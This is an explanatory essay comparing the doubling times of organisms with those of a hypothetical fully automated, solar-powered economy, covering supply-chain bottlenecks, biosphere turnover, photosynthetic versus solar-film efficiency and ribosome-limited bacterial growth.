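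Binder reaches a similar conclusion about molecular manufacturing. Smaller machines wouldn't make copper conduct better or chemical bonds store more energy, so a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. If it could do everything where the sunlight fell, the main limit would be the thickness of the solar panels. Binder says energy requirements alone then couldn't rule out doubling times of several days. That is still slower than the hours supporters of molecular manufacturing expect for a single factory, which gets its electricity from outside.

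### Chips and other complex goods

Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace with his power system. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics. The estimate of weeks is therefore much less certain for the whole economy than for its energy supply.

Chip production might delay even yearly doubling. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology could be tricky. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip plants are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long construction times by expanding the chip industry more. If a plant takes two years to build and the economy doubles every year, a plant started now must be large enough for an economy four times the present size.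 That is affordable when data centres are only about half a per cent of output.

The commenter doubted that extra money could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another participant asked whether the problem applied to all chips or only to those that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. Industry-wide averages can't settle this, because they don't show whether only a few suppliers can make an essential machine. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

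### Whether machines can do all the work

All of Binder's growth rates assume that AI and robots that can replace workers already exist, and that the AI needs about as much computing power as the human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he thinks growth could be much slower, though not for long, because computing costs keep falling.

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives this some support, finding that growth accelerates in basic economic models if machines take over all labour. But it warns that something other than a shortage of workers may be limiting growth today.

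A few tasks might also still need people. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from other tasks could move into the remaining jobs, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The argument works well for jobs that most people can learn quickly. If the last tasks were repairing chip-making equipment or certifying reactors, the shortage would begin much sooner, because few of the displaced workers could do them without years of training.

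## The case that growth rates do not carry over from organisms to machines

A sceptic can accept the measured doubling times for bacteria, rats and other organisms and still deny that they are evidence about machines. On this view, a doubling time is a property of a whole system and depends on what the system takes in, how its parts work together and what it makes, and organisms differ from factories in all three.

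The sceptic's best argument is that different processes determine how fast organisms and machines replicate. A fast bacterium's doubling time depends mainly on how quickly its ribosomes can build more ribosomes. Flies, rats and cattle also build their bodies with ribosomes, from much the same chemicals, so it isn't surprising that their doubling times follow a common trend. A steel mill has no ribosomes, and the time it takes to build a second mill depends on different processes, so we have no reason to expect mills to follow the same trend.

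Ayres (2004), in *On the life cycle metaphor*, lists four differences between nature and the economy and concludes that ecological concepts are often misleading when economists borrow them. He was writing about resource accounting, not self-copying machines, but two of the differences, what the systems make and how they evolve, bear directly on growth.

We can judge how much a difference between organisms and machines matters by asking whether it follows from a law of physics, a design or the current state of technology. Only a law of physics would hold machines back permanently, since engineers can change designs and technology improves. Some differences favour machines.

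### Materials

Six light elements (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur) make up nearly all of a cell's dry mass. Cells take them from air and water and combine them at mild temperatures. Machines need steel, copper, glass and purified silicon, and Ayres notes that the economy uses a far wider range of elements than living things do. No known organism grows much above 120 °C, while iron melts at about 1,540 °C.

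The chemistry doesn't make metal slower to produce than living tissue. Extracting a kilogram of iron from ore takes at least 7 megajoules, and a kilogram of aluminium takes at least 29. A kilogram of dry wood stores about 18 megajoules, all of which the tree had to capture. By this measure, iron takes less energy to make than wood. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy.

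High temperatures favor large equipment. A furnace loses heat through its surface, so one ten times as wide loses only about a tenth as much heat per kilogram of contents. Industry therefore smelts metal in large plants, which take longer to build than small ones. A cell at the temperature of its surroundings has no such reason to be large. Some heat loss is unavoidable, but engineers can improve the insulation or accept some wasted heat in order to use smaller furnaces, which they can build sooner. Binder included the smelters when he calculated that a power system could double in about two weeks, which suggests that the need for metal doesn't by itself force doubling to take a year.

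No known organism builds its body from metal or makes computer chips, so biology provides no measured doubling time for a system that does either. Some organisms do make hard materials without a furnace. Diatoms, single-celled algae, build shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, in cold seawater.

### Assembly and transport

Cells don't need to place most of their parts, because random thermal motion brings them together. An object of mass m at temperature T has a typical thermal speed of

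v = √(3k_B T / m)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 15 metres per second for an average protein and less than 4 nanometres per second for a one-gram screw. The protein constantly bumps into water molecules and changes direction, but it soon meets a partner with a matching surface and sticks to it. Millions of proteins can do this at the same time. The screw would wait practically forever.

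A law of physics prevents ordinary machines from assembling themselves as proteins do, so factories must spend energy and equipment on moving each part into place. But faster assembly alone may do little to shorten a factory's doubling time. A car can go through final assembly in about a day, while building a car plant takes months or years.

Thermal motion also works only over short distances. The time a molecule takes to drift a distance x is roughly

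t = x² / 6D

where D measures how freely it moves. For a typical protein inside a bacterium, D is about 10 square micrometres per second. The protein crosses one micrometre in about a sixtieth of a second, but it would need almost five hours to cross a millimetre and more than 500 years to cross a metre.

Larger cells therefore carry some of their cargo. *If Anyone Builds It* cites kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres, so at that speed kinesin takes about a week to travel one metre. A container ship covers 1,000 kilometres in little more than a day. Industry moves materials much faster than cells do, but also much farther.

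Those distances would only slightly slow an economy that doubles yearly, but they are a strong objection to weekly doubling. Suppose materials spend 55 days at sea between the mine and the finished machine, in five voyages of 11 days each. The equation used for construction delays then gives a doubling time of 1.1 years for an economy that would otherwise double in a year, and four weeks for one that would otherwise double in a week.

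Designers could put the factories next to one another so that machines wouldn't have to cross an ocean five times during production, but they can't choose where the ore is.

### One product or thousands

A growing bacterium mostly makes more of itself. Ayres extends this to the whole biosphere, which in his account makes no products as such, only wastes, dead matter and more of itself. An economy, by contrast, makes thousands of different goods, many of which don't help to produce anything else.

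Making other things slows a replicator down. Suppose a bacterium that doubles in 20 minutes devotes a share s of its production to something that doesn't help it grow. Its growth rate falls in proportion, so its doubling time in minutes becomes

T = 20 / (1 − s)

At s = 50 per cent, it doubles in 40 minutes, and at 99 per cent in 33 hours. Real cells tend to slow down more than this, because they need some of their proteins no matter how slowly they grow. In an economy, s is partly a choice, because a country could put most of its output into new factories for several years and make consumer goods later.

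Even an economy that made only factories would need a huge variety of parts and tools, which was Wiblin's worry when he questioned Shulman's use of organisms. But cells show that variety alone needn't make growth slow. *E. coli* has genes for more than 4,000 proteins, and its ribosomes can make all of them.

Industry has no equally versatile tool. A steel press can't make lubricant and an oil refinery can't make presses, so industry has to expand both together, along with everything else they need. This difference comes from design and present technology, but it may be the hardest to remove. A ribosome can make thousands of different proteins because they are all chains of the same 20 or so amino acids. It is much harder to imagine one tool that could make steel beams, lubricating oil and computer chips.

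### What evolution selected for

Every living cell descends from an unbroken line of cells that copied themselves. At one division every 15 hours, the estimated rate for *E. coli* in the wild, three billion years would allow nearly two trillion generations. Industry has had about ten generations of factories, if each generation lasts 25 years and the count starts 250 years ago.

Those factories also faced a different kind of selection. Ayres points out that economic selection depends on competition between individuals or firms, and that new designs come from inventors instead of random mutations. A toolmaker can prosper by selling lathes that save labour and last for decades, even if they would make more lathes very slowly, so nobody has had much reason to design an industry that copies itself quickly.

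Given this history, the first self-copying factories will likely be clumsy compared with cells. But they might improve quickly, because engineers have hardly tried to make factories reproduce fast.

Another difference, according to *Modelling the Threat from AI*, is that machines run down while life has maintained complex structures for billions of years. But the laws of thermodynamics apply equally to both. Organisms last because they use energy to repair themselves and produce replacements, and robots that did the same for a factory could keep it running. This difference reflects present technology, since most factories still depend on people for repairs. Whether machines could keep errors from building up over many copies is a separate problem.

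### How long the biosphere takes to produce its own mass

The biosphere as a whole might be a better comparison for industry than a single organism such as a fly, because it makes nearly all its own food, while a fly depends on fruit that it didn't grow.

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. They counted carbon because the amount of water in organisms varies so much. *Primary Production of the Biosphere* (1998) estimated that plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria add about 105 billion tonnes of carbon to living matter each year, after subtracting what they use for their own energy. The biosphere therefore takes about

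550 / 105 = 5.2 years

to produce its own mass. This is its turnover time, the size of a stock divided by the rate at which new material enters it.

The estimate of total mass could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, which puts the turnover time between about three and nine years. Much of the uncertainty is about microbes deep underground. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* reports a later estimate with about a third as much carbon in bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). Using that estimate would lower the total to about 500 billion tonnes, but the turnover time would still be roughly five years.

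The average hides an enormous difference between land and sea.

| Stock | Carbon in the stock (billion tonnes) | Carbon added per year (billion tonnes) | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life | 550 | 105 | 5.2 years |
| Land plants | 450 | 56 | 8 years |
| Land plants, leaves and roots only | 150 | 56 | 2.7 years |
| All ocean producers | 1 to 1.3 | 49 | 7 to 10 days |
| Open-ocean phytoplankton | 0.3 | 49 | About 2 days |

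Phytoplankton are the microscopic organisms that carry out most of the ocean's photosynthesis. *The biomass composition of the oceans* (Bar-On and Milo, 2019) gives the larger figure for ocean producers, which includes seaweed and seagrass. The two-day figure is slightly too low because the 49 billion tonnes also include production near the coast.

Land plants and ocean producers use the same basic photosynthesis, yet their turnover times differ by a factor of 300 to 400. Much of the difference comes from structure. Bar-On and colleagues found that stems and trunks, which are mostly woody and chemically almost inactive, make up about 70 per cent of plant mass. Hayadan's *Comprehensive coverage* explains that extra mass helps a land plant compete for sunlight by growing taller than its neighbours, while in the ocean small, light organisms near the surface get more sun.

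This comparison supports the sceptical case because it shows that two systems with the same chemistry can turn over at different rates. Like a tree, an economy has a lot of structure, including roads, buildings and pylons. But the comparison also shows how much designers might gain by leaving structure out. Binder's thin solar films, which lie on the ground for a year, are closer to phytoplankton than to trees in this respect.

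### Why turnover is not growth

Neither five years nor one week is a doubling time. If B is the mass of living things, P the mass they produce in a year and L the mass lost to death and decay, then

dB/dt = P − L

In a mature forest, P and L are nearly equal, so the forest can replace its whole mass many times without growing. The same is roughly true of the biosphere. If it had doubled every five years since 1900, it would now be more than ten million times as heavy. Bar-On and colleagues report that the mass of plants has instead fallen by about half since before civilisation, mainly because people have cleared and managed land.

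Stopping all the losses wouldn't make plant mass double at regular intervals either. *Primary Production of the Biosphere* found that light, nutrients, temperature and water limit production in different places, so doubling the mass of plants wouldn't double production. If production stayed at 105 billion tonnes a year, the first doubling would take 5.2 years and the second 10.5.

Turnover can also be much slower than an organism's maximum growth. If nothing ate the ocean's producers and their production rose in step with their mass, a turnover time of a week would mean a doubling time of about five days. The fastest cyanobacteria double in 1.5 hours in the laboratory, where they get far more light, warmth and nutrients than in most of the ocean.

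Industry has a similar gap between turnover and growth, and consumption limits its growth much as grazing limits the growth of plankton. In Forethought's figures for American manufacturing, the machinery and buildings are worth about two years of the sector's output. But the world economy takes far longer than two years to double, because people consume most of what it makes and some of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

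A stock that turns over quickly doesn't necessarily grow faster than one that turns over slowly. The Encyclopedia of the Environment reports an estimate that the dry mass of everything people have made overtook the dry mass of all life in about 2020. People took all of history to accumulate what the biosphere produces in about five years, but only the human-made stock is growing.

### Whether an economy resembles an ecosystem

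An economy looks more like an ecosystem than an organism, since each firm makes a few things and buys the rest from others. An organism's parts follow one set of genes and grow together. In an ecosystem, each species mostly makes more of itself and depends on other species for food.

When one part of a system grows much faster than the parts it depends on, the slower parts eventually limit it. Suppose the flies in an orchard eat a millionth of its fruit and double every two days. After about 40 days they are eating all of it. From then on, they can increase only as fast as the trees, which might take three years to double. A robot factory that could copy itself in a week would be limited in the same way if steel and chip production doubled once a year.

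On this argument, the best biological comparison for a growing economy would be an ecosystem spreading over empty ground, rather than a population of flies with unlimited food. Forests that regrow on cleared land usually take decades to recover their former mass, which is slower than almost any forecast for automated industry.

However, economies can respond to shortages in ways that ecosystems can't. Flies starve when fruit runs out because they can't plant more trees, whereas a chip shortage raises prices and gives firms a reason to build more chip plants. Ayres lists nature's lack of markets and money as one of his four differences, since organisms get what they need from one another by predation, parasitism or theft. A planner or a market can move an economy towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, so its growth needn't resemble a forest's.

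Ayres denies that an economy closely resembles an ecosystem. He thinks the nearest match in nature is a colony of ants, termites or bees, though he says even these lack real choices and anything like a market. Bees show how a colony can reproduce more slowly than its members develop. A worker honeybee takes about three weeks to grow from an egg, while a colony typically splits about once a year. This matches Binder's estimate for industry only by coincidence, since the colony's timing depends largely on the season and the supply of flowers.

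The economist Herman Daly disagreed with Ayres, arguing in *On Economics as a Life Science* that the similarities between biology and economics run deep because both study the process of life. Hess (2010), in *The Ecosystem*, asks whether industrial ecology, the field that compares industry with living systems, uses a model or a metaphor. Either can suggest useful questions, such as which supplier will run short first. But only a model, in which quantities in one system correspond to quantities in the other, would let us calculate an industrial growth rate from a biological one. Nobody has shown that forests or flies provide such a model.

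Automation would also reduce some of the differences Ayres sees between the economy and the biosphere. He writes that labour is an input to the economy but not an output, and that the economy has no primary producer equivalent to plants. Factories that made robots would turn labour into an output, and solar panels could do the job of plants. A fully automated, solar-powered economy would still differ in having to make a much wider range of goods.

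### Advantages that cells lack

Machines can run on nuclear power or on electricity from a distant power station, and furnaces can drive reactions that are too slow at body temperature, using heat that would kill a cell. These advantages might let machines grow faster than the sceptic expects. But they are also further differences between machines and organisms, so they don't make organisms a better guide to machine doubling times.

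Engineers can also redesign a whole system at once, which evolution can't do. Binder, for example, could change the panels, cables and batteries of his power system together.

Machines can share improvements much faster than organisms can. A useful mutation may need hundreds of generations to spread through a population, while a company can send new software to every robot in a day. New hardware spreads more slowly, because factories have to build more machines or replace old ones. If the stock of machines doubles every year and every new machine uses an improved design, half of all machines will have the design after one year and seven-eighths after three. If the stock doubles every month, the design will reach seven-eighths in three months, so faster growth would also speed up later improvements.

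## Energy: sunlight, leaves and solar panels

Organisms might multiply faster than industry because they gather energy better. We can check this for organisms that live on light by comparing how much energy a leaf and a solar panel capture from the same square metre. Organisms that live on sugar need separate treatment because something else gathered their energy.

### Energy gathered elsewhere

In Hoffart and colleagues' tank, *V. natriegens* doubled every 28 minutes and turned each gram of glucose into about 0.38 grams of cells. A kilogram of new cells therefore takes 2.6 kilograms of glucose, which contains about 41 megajoules. Supplying that much energy in 28 minutes takes 24 kilowatts.

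Sunlight is a dilute source of energy by comparison. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) gives an annual average of about 170 watts per square metre at the Earth's surface. A sunny site gets about 200. A field of crops that stored 1 per cent of those 200 watts would supply 2 watts per square metre, so feeding one kilogram of bacteria would take at least 1.2 hectares. After twenty doublings, which would take less than ten hours, the bacteria would need nearly 13,000 square kilometres.

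Sunlight doesn't limit the growth of laboratory cultures because they are fed sugar that crops took months to make. The same is true of yeast, flies and rats, so their doubling times don't show how fast a system can gather its own energy. Duckweed, algae and cyanobacteria are better evidence because they collect sunlight themselves.

### From sunlight to plant matter

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated the smallest possible loss at each step of photosynthesis. The table gives the percentage of the original sunlight left after each step.

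| Step | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Plants can't use light outside 400–700 nanometres | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Leaves reflect some light and let some through | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Blue light's extra energy turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamics limits useful work | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Making carbohydrate takes energy | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration wastes energy | 6.5 | 8.5 |
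| Respiration burns some of the sugar | 4.6 | 6.0 |

A blue photon carries 75 per cent more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll quickly loses the difference as heat. Only about 63 per cent of a red photon's energy is available for work.

A plant needs two molecules of NADPH, which supplies electrons, and three of ATP, which supplies energy, to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into carbohydrate. Making the two NADPH takes eight photons. Those photons also move 12 protons across a membrane, and the cell can make one ATP for every four protons that flow back, which gives the three ATP it needs. Per mole of carbon dioxide, the photons provide 874 kilojoules of available energy, of which the carbohydrate stores 477.

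The next loss occurs because Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes captures oxygen instead. The plant processes the resulting waste through photorespiration. Each oxygen capture uses about nine photons, which at 25 °C raises the average number needed to capture a carbon dioxide molecule from 8 to 13. This happens in wheat, rice and soybeans, which are C3 plants, named after the three-carbon molecule that Rubisco makes first. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, prevent most oxygen captures by concentrating carbon dioxide around Rubisco, but this uses four extra photons per carbon dioxide molecule.

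The final ceilings of 4.6 and 6 per cent assume a leaf at 30 °C and roughly the 2009 level of carbon dioxide. The team's earlier paper, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), gives the same figures and adds that C4 plants would lose their advantage as carbon dioxide approached 700 parts per million.

These ceilings apply to photosynthesis as it evolved. For example, plants use two light-collecting systems in series, and both absorb nearly the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this cuts efficiency almost in half compared with two systems that absorb different parts of the spectrum. An ordinary silicon solar cell, which has only one light-collecting system, has a physical limit of about 32 per cent.

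### What crops, ponds and duckweed achieve

Real plants fall well short of the ceilings, mainly because in bright light they absorb photons faster than their enzymes can use the energy. A leaf in dim light can use more than 80 per cent of the photons it absorbs. Zhu and colleagues report that this share can fall to 25 per cent at half of full sunlight and below 10 per cent at full sunlight.

*Improving crop yield potential* puts the efficiency of current crops in good conditions at about 2 per cent for C3 plants and 3 per cent for C4. Blankenship and colleagues find that crops usually store no more than 1 per cent of a year's sunlight, since they don't cover the ground all year. *Miscanthus*, a tall grass related to maize, converts light about as efficiently as maize does. It produced 60 per cent more plant matter in the American Midwest because its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier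 in spring and stayed green four weeks longer.

Algae can do better. The green alga *Picochlorum celeri* produced an average of 31 grams of dry matter per square metre per day in Arizona ponds from June to September 2020, according to *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*. This is among the highest outdoor yields for any alga. In June, each square metre of pond received about 30 megajoules of sunlight a day and produced 27 grams of dry matter. If dry algae store 20 megajoules per kilogram, the alga stored about 1.8 per cent of the sunlight's energy.

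The same alga doubled in about 2.5 hours in thin laboratory cultures. The Arizona ponds were 20 centimetres deep, so at half a gram of algae per litre they would hold 100 grams per square metre. At 31 grams per square metre a day, the algae would need more than three days to produce their own mass, about thirty times as long as in the laboratory. Night explains perhaps a factor of two, and much of the rest comes from cells shading one another.

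Yields are lower over a full year. *Algal Biomass Production via Open Pond Algae Farm Cultivation* (Klein, Davis and Wiatrowski, 2024) reports an average of 16.7 grams a day from the same test site, which grew *P. celeri* in the warm months and another alga in the cold ones. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), where the three work, has tracked such yields since 2015. The first figure was 8.5 grams and the target is 25. The 16.7-gram average is down from the 18.5 grams NREL reported the year before.

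Part of a high yield may also be stored food. *Production and structural characterization of a new type of polysaccharide* describes industrial ponds of the cyanobacterium *Arthrospira* that reached 27.5 grams a day. The growers had kept the cells short of nitrogen, and carbohydrate made up more than 45 per cent of their dry weight.

Duckweed can double in 16 to 24 hours, according to *Duckweed Is a Promising Feedstock of Biofuels*, but estimates of its yield vary widely. *Positive effects of duckweed polycultures on starch and protein accumulation* gives 39 to 106 tonnes of dry matter per hectare per year, or 11 to 29 grams per square metre per day. Both figures are extrapolated from field studies, and the upper one would require nearly perfect conditions all year. *Lemnaceae as a poultry feed supplement* gives about 30 tonnes, or 8 grams per square metre per day. That is still ten times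 the soybean yield it lists, though the soybean figure probably covers only the beans.

Duckweed's yield per square metre is therefore no better than that of algae. It doubles quickly because it has little mass per square metre. A full covering weighs about 300 grams per square metre fresh and perhaps 20 grams dry. At 8 grams a day, the plants would produce their own dry mass in two and a half days.

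### Attempts to raise the ceiling

Most recent effort has gone into photorespiration. A plant normally processes Rubisco's waste in several parts of the cell and releases carbon dioxide far from the enzyme, so some of it escapes. *Shortcutting photorespiration* (Meacham‐Hensold, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reviews genetic changes that process the waste near Rubisco instead, so the plant is more likely to recapture the carbon dioxide. One version, which uses an enzyme from algae, increased the growth of tobacco in field trials and helped it cope with heat.

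It isn't clear why this version works. Normal photorespiration uses five molecules of ATP and three of NADPH each time Rubisco binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. The tobacco version uses about 7.4 of ATP and the same amount of NADPH, if the plant recaptures all the carbon dioxide it releases. Based on these figures, the plants should grow more slowly.

A similar change in rice increased growth but left the plants with fewer seeds, according to *Not just Rubisco*. Researchers later avoided the seed loss by making one of the added genes respond to light.

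Leaves also protect themselves from bright light by turning some of it into heat, and they continue for a while after a cloud dims the light. *Plant Genetic Engineering* reports that rice which adjusted faster produced 11 to 16 per cent more plant matter. This is a small gain for a replicator, since 16 per cent more growth shortens the time a plant takes to produce its own mass by only 14 per cent. Halving the weight of its leaves would shorten that time by 50 per cent, provided they still caught as much light.

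### A leaf against a solar film

A solar panel captures far more energy than a leaf. Electricity is harder to store than plant matter, so Blankenship and colleagues made the comparison fairer by assuming that the panels' electricity is used to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. With the commercial panels of 2011, this would store about 10 or 11 per cent of the energy in a year's sunlight as hydrogen, at least ten times as much as most crops store.

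How quickly a surface can pay for its own replacement also depends on how much energy it takes to make. The time is

T = me / (ηS)

where m is the mass per square metre, e the energy needed to make a kilogram, η the efficiency and S the average sunlight.

At the maximum C3 photosynthetic efficiency of 4.6 per cent, leaves receiving 200 watts of sunlight per square metre store 9.2 watts, or about 0.8 megajoules a day. At 20 megajoules per kilogram of dry leaf, this is enough for 40 grams of new leaf a day. A layer of leaves with a dry mass of 100 grams per square metre would therefore take two and a half days to produce its own mass.

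Binder's design for a solar film weighs the same. Most of the film is plastic, and the two layers that absorb light weigh less than 5 grams together. He expects it to convert 25 per cent of sunlight to electricity in standard tests and 20 per cent in use, after losses to dust, heat and wiring, for an output of 40 watts.

| | Leaf at the C3 ceiling | Leaf at 1 per cent | Binder's solar film |
|---|---|---|---|
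| Dry mass per square metre | 100 g | 100 g | 100 g |
| Energy to replace it | 2 MJ | 2 MJ | 4.1 MJ |
| Average power | 9.2 W | 2 W | 40 W |
| Time to supply that energy | 2.5 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |

The film, which nobody has made, would capture more than four times as much power as the best possible leaf, but each kilogram would take twice as much energy to make, so it would collect the energy used to make it about twice as fast as the leaf.

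The 1.2-day figure covers only the film. Adding the local cables and a converter to raise the voltage brings the payback time to 1.7 days, and adding batteries for the night brings it to 4.3 days. Factories and delays then bring the shortest doubling time for Binder's power systems to between 9 and 23 days.

The leaf needs fewer additions because it builds itself. The 4.6 per cent already excludes the energy used for growth and repair, and the 100 grams include the ribosomes and enzymes that make the next leaf. The plant can also store sugar overnight, so it needs no separate battery. Most land plants must also grow stems and roots. If these took half of all new growth, the leaves would need five days instead of two and a half to produce their own mass in new leaves. Duckweed has almost no stem or root. At the C3 ceiling, its 20 grams per square metre could produce another 20 grams in half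 a day, which is close to its fastest measured doubling times.

Today's solar panels capture more energy than duckweed does, so energy capture doesn't explain why duckweed outgrows the solar industry. But panels take far more energy to make. If a panel delivers 32 watts per square metre and takes a year to repay the energy used to make it, that energy must have been about a gigajoule per square metre. Binder's film would take 1/250 as much. Duckweed's advantages are that it is light and contains its own factory. Engineers have a better chance of copying the lightness than the built-in factory.

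### When the surface is full

Fast doubling on sunlight also needs empty space. Plants shade one another as they fill a surface, so their growth turns from exponential to linear, as it did for the cyanobacterium UTEX 2973 in a thick culture. If M is the plants' mass per square metre and P the most they can add in a day, a simple model is

dM/dt = P(1 − e^(−kM))

where k measures how much light each gram blocks. When M is small, growth is close to kPM, which is proportional to mass and therefore exponential. When M is large, growth is close to P, however much plant matter there is.

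Suppose P is 40 grams a day and 100 grams of leaves block 90 per cent of the light. One gram of leaves then doubles in about 18 hours, 100 grams in 2.6 days, and 400 grams in ten days. In practice, growth would stop before the leaves reached 800 grams, because the shaded ones would burn more sugar than they made.

*Duckweed Is a Promising Feedstock of Biofuels* describes duckweed growth as nearly exponential when the plants are sparse and linear when they are crowded. *Modeling Growth Dynamics of Lemna minor* also found less growth in week-long indoor trials when the plants started more densely. In *Density Dependence Influences the Efficacy of Wastewater Remediation by Lemna minor*, the same starting amount of duckweed grew faster and yielded more in containers with more surface area. Growers can add surface by stacking trays under lamps, but the lamps need power from somewhere else.

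Any system that runs on sunlight must therefore double its area each time it doubles its output. This is difficult for an organism that can spread only at its edges. If a circular mat of duckweed spread outwards by 10 centimetres a day, a mat with a radius of 1 metre would double its area in about four days, but one with a radius of 10 metres would take about 41 days. Wind and water help by carrying plants to new places.

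Industry could carry solar film to empty land much more easily. Moving a square metre of Binder's film 1,000 kilometres by rail would use about 0.03 megajoules, less than 1 per cent of the energy needed to make the film.

The world uses about 20 terawatts, according to *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems*. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying that much would take 500,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Spain. Earth's land area is about 300 times larger, or a little over eight doublings. If the film doubled every ten days, it would grow from the area of Spain to cover all the land in under three months.

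Some materials could run short sooner. Binder's film uses iodine, and supplying about five times the world's present energy use with it would take more iodine than all known reserves contain. Industry could extract iodine from seawater at higher cost, or engineers could choose a different light-absorbing layer. A shortage of land would be harder to overcome, since further growth would need more efficient panels or another source of energy, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected at sea or in space.

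## How long a machine or a cell takes to process its own mass

Solar panels capture more energy per square metre than duckweed does, so cells must owe their speed to something else, possibly machinery that produces more material for its weight. Mass-specific productivity, q, is the mass a machine or cell produces per unit of time, divided by its own mass. A one-tonne machine that makes 100 kilograms of parts a day has a q of 0.1 per day, so it takes ten days (1/q) to process its own mass.

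This time sets a floor on doubling time only if the output is more machines of the same kind. A 10-kilogram pump may move 10 kilograms of water every second, but it will never produce a second pump. Many machines fall between these cases, because they make some of their own parts and get the rest from elsewhere. If a machine supplies a share a of its own mass, its output limits the doubling time T to

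T ≥ ln 2 × a / q

The one-tonne machine needs at least a week to double if it makes all of its own mass, and at least two days if it makes 30 per cent of it and its suppliers keep up. The formula assumes that many machines share the work and that each new one starts work at once. For a single machine whose copy starts work only when complete, the minimum doubling time is a/q.

### The ribosome

A bacterial ribosome has a mass of about 2.5 million daltons, where one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. It adds about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, and each adds about 110 daltons. The time it takes to process its own mass is therefore

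2,500,000 / (20 × 110) ≈ 1,140 seconds

or 19 minutes. At 15 amino acids a second, it would take 25 minutes.

This is close to the 20 minutes *E. coli* takes to double in broth, but the match is largely a coincidence. *V. natriegens* also depends on ribosomes, yet it doubles in about 10 minutes at its peak. It can do this because ribosomes make only the protein in new ribosomes. Enzymes called RNA polymerases make the RNA, which is about two-thirds of a ribosome's mass.

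BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time* gives a better calculation, from a 2011 paper by Dill, Ghosh and Schmit. A ribosome contains 55 proteins with about 7,400 amino acids, so at 15 a second one ribosome could make a full set in about eight minutes. If a cell contained no other protein and its ribosomes shared the work, the number of ribosomes would double in ln 2 times that long, or 5.7 minutes. The eight-minute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, according to BioNumbers.

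Adding ribosomes doesn't lower this floor, because the cell must copy the extra ones too. Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* after calculating, for each of the main processes in *E. coli*, the smallest number of enzymes that could supply a new cell in the observed doubling time. They found that no single process generally limits growth, but that the time ribosomes need to copy themselves sets a firm limit on its rate.

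Ribosomal RNA adds a second loop, since ribosomes make the polymerases that make it. Kostinski and colleagues derived a separate speed limit from this loop, according to APS Physics.

### Why bacteria grow more slowly than their ribosomes could

Real cells need many proteins besides those in ribosomes. Let φ be the share of a cell's protein that belongs to working ribosomes. If each ribosome adds k amino acids a second and contains L of them, the cell's protein grows at a rate of

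r = φk / L

With k = 15 and L = 7,400, the doubling time is 5.7/φ minutes. A cell that doubles in 20 minutes must have about 28 per cent of its protein in working ribosomes. A cell with 10 per cent would take 57 minutes to double.

In 2010 Scott, Hwa and colleagues explained how food determines this share. Physics Today's *Cell growth, gene expression, and their interdependence* (2011) reports that their model predicts growth without the details of the cell's chemical network. *Systems and Photosystems* describes the model as dividing a cell's protein into three parts. One part stays roughly constant at any growth rate, another belongs to ribosomes, and the last takes in and processes food. A cell that makes more of either of the last two has room for less of the other.

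Suppose the constant part is half of the protein. Let κₜ be the growth rate that ribosomes could support if they made up all the protein, and κₙ the same for the proteins that process food. The cell grows fastest when neither group waits for the other, which gives

r = ½ κₜκₙ / (κₜ + κₙ)

From the figures above, κₜ is 7.3 per hour. The table shows what happens if κₙ starts at the same value.

| Conditions | Ribosomes' share of protein | Doubling time |
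|---|---|---|
| Both groups work normally | 25% | 23 minutes |
| Food takes twice as much protein to process | 17% | 34 minutes |
| A drug halves the speed of ribosomes | 33% | 34 minutes |
| Food needs no processing | 50% | 11 minutes |

Poor food and the drug slow growth equally, but they change the ribosomes' share in opposite directions. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* reports the same pattern in real bacteria. Cells grow more slowly both on poorer food and when their ribosomes are partly blocked, but they have fewer ribosomes in the first case and more in the second. These two relationships are called the bacterial growth laws. They are strong evidence for the model, because a simple rule that slow-growing cells have fewer ribosomes would get the second one wrong.

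Hui, Silverman and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative proteomic analysis reveals a simple strategy of global resource allocation*, tested the idea of protein groups more directly by measuring the masses of proteins in *E. coli*. They found several groups whose total masses each rose or fell linearly with growth rate.

The first growth law says that a cell's ribosome content rises linearly with its growth rate. Very slow-growing cells have more ribosomes than this predicts, so some ribosomes may be idle or working slowly. *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* points to another limit on growth, the amount of DNA relative to cell size. A cell that grows without copying its DNA eventually has too few copies of its genes to sustain its growth rate.

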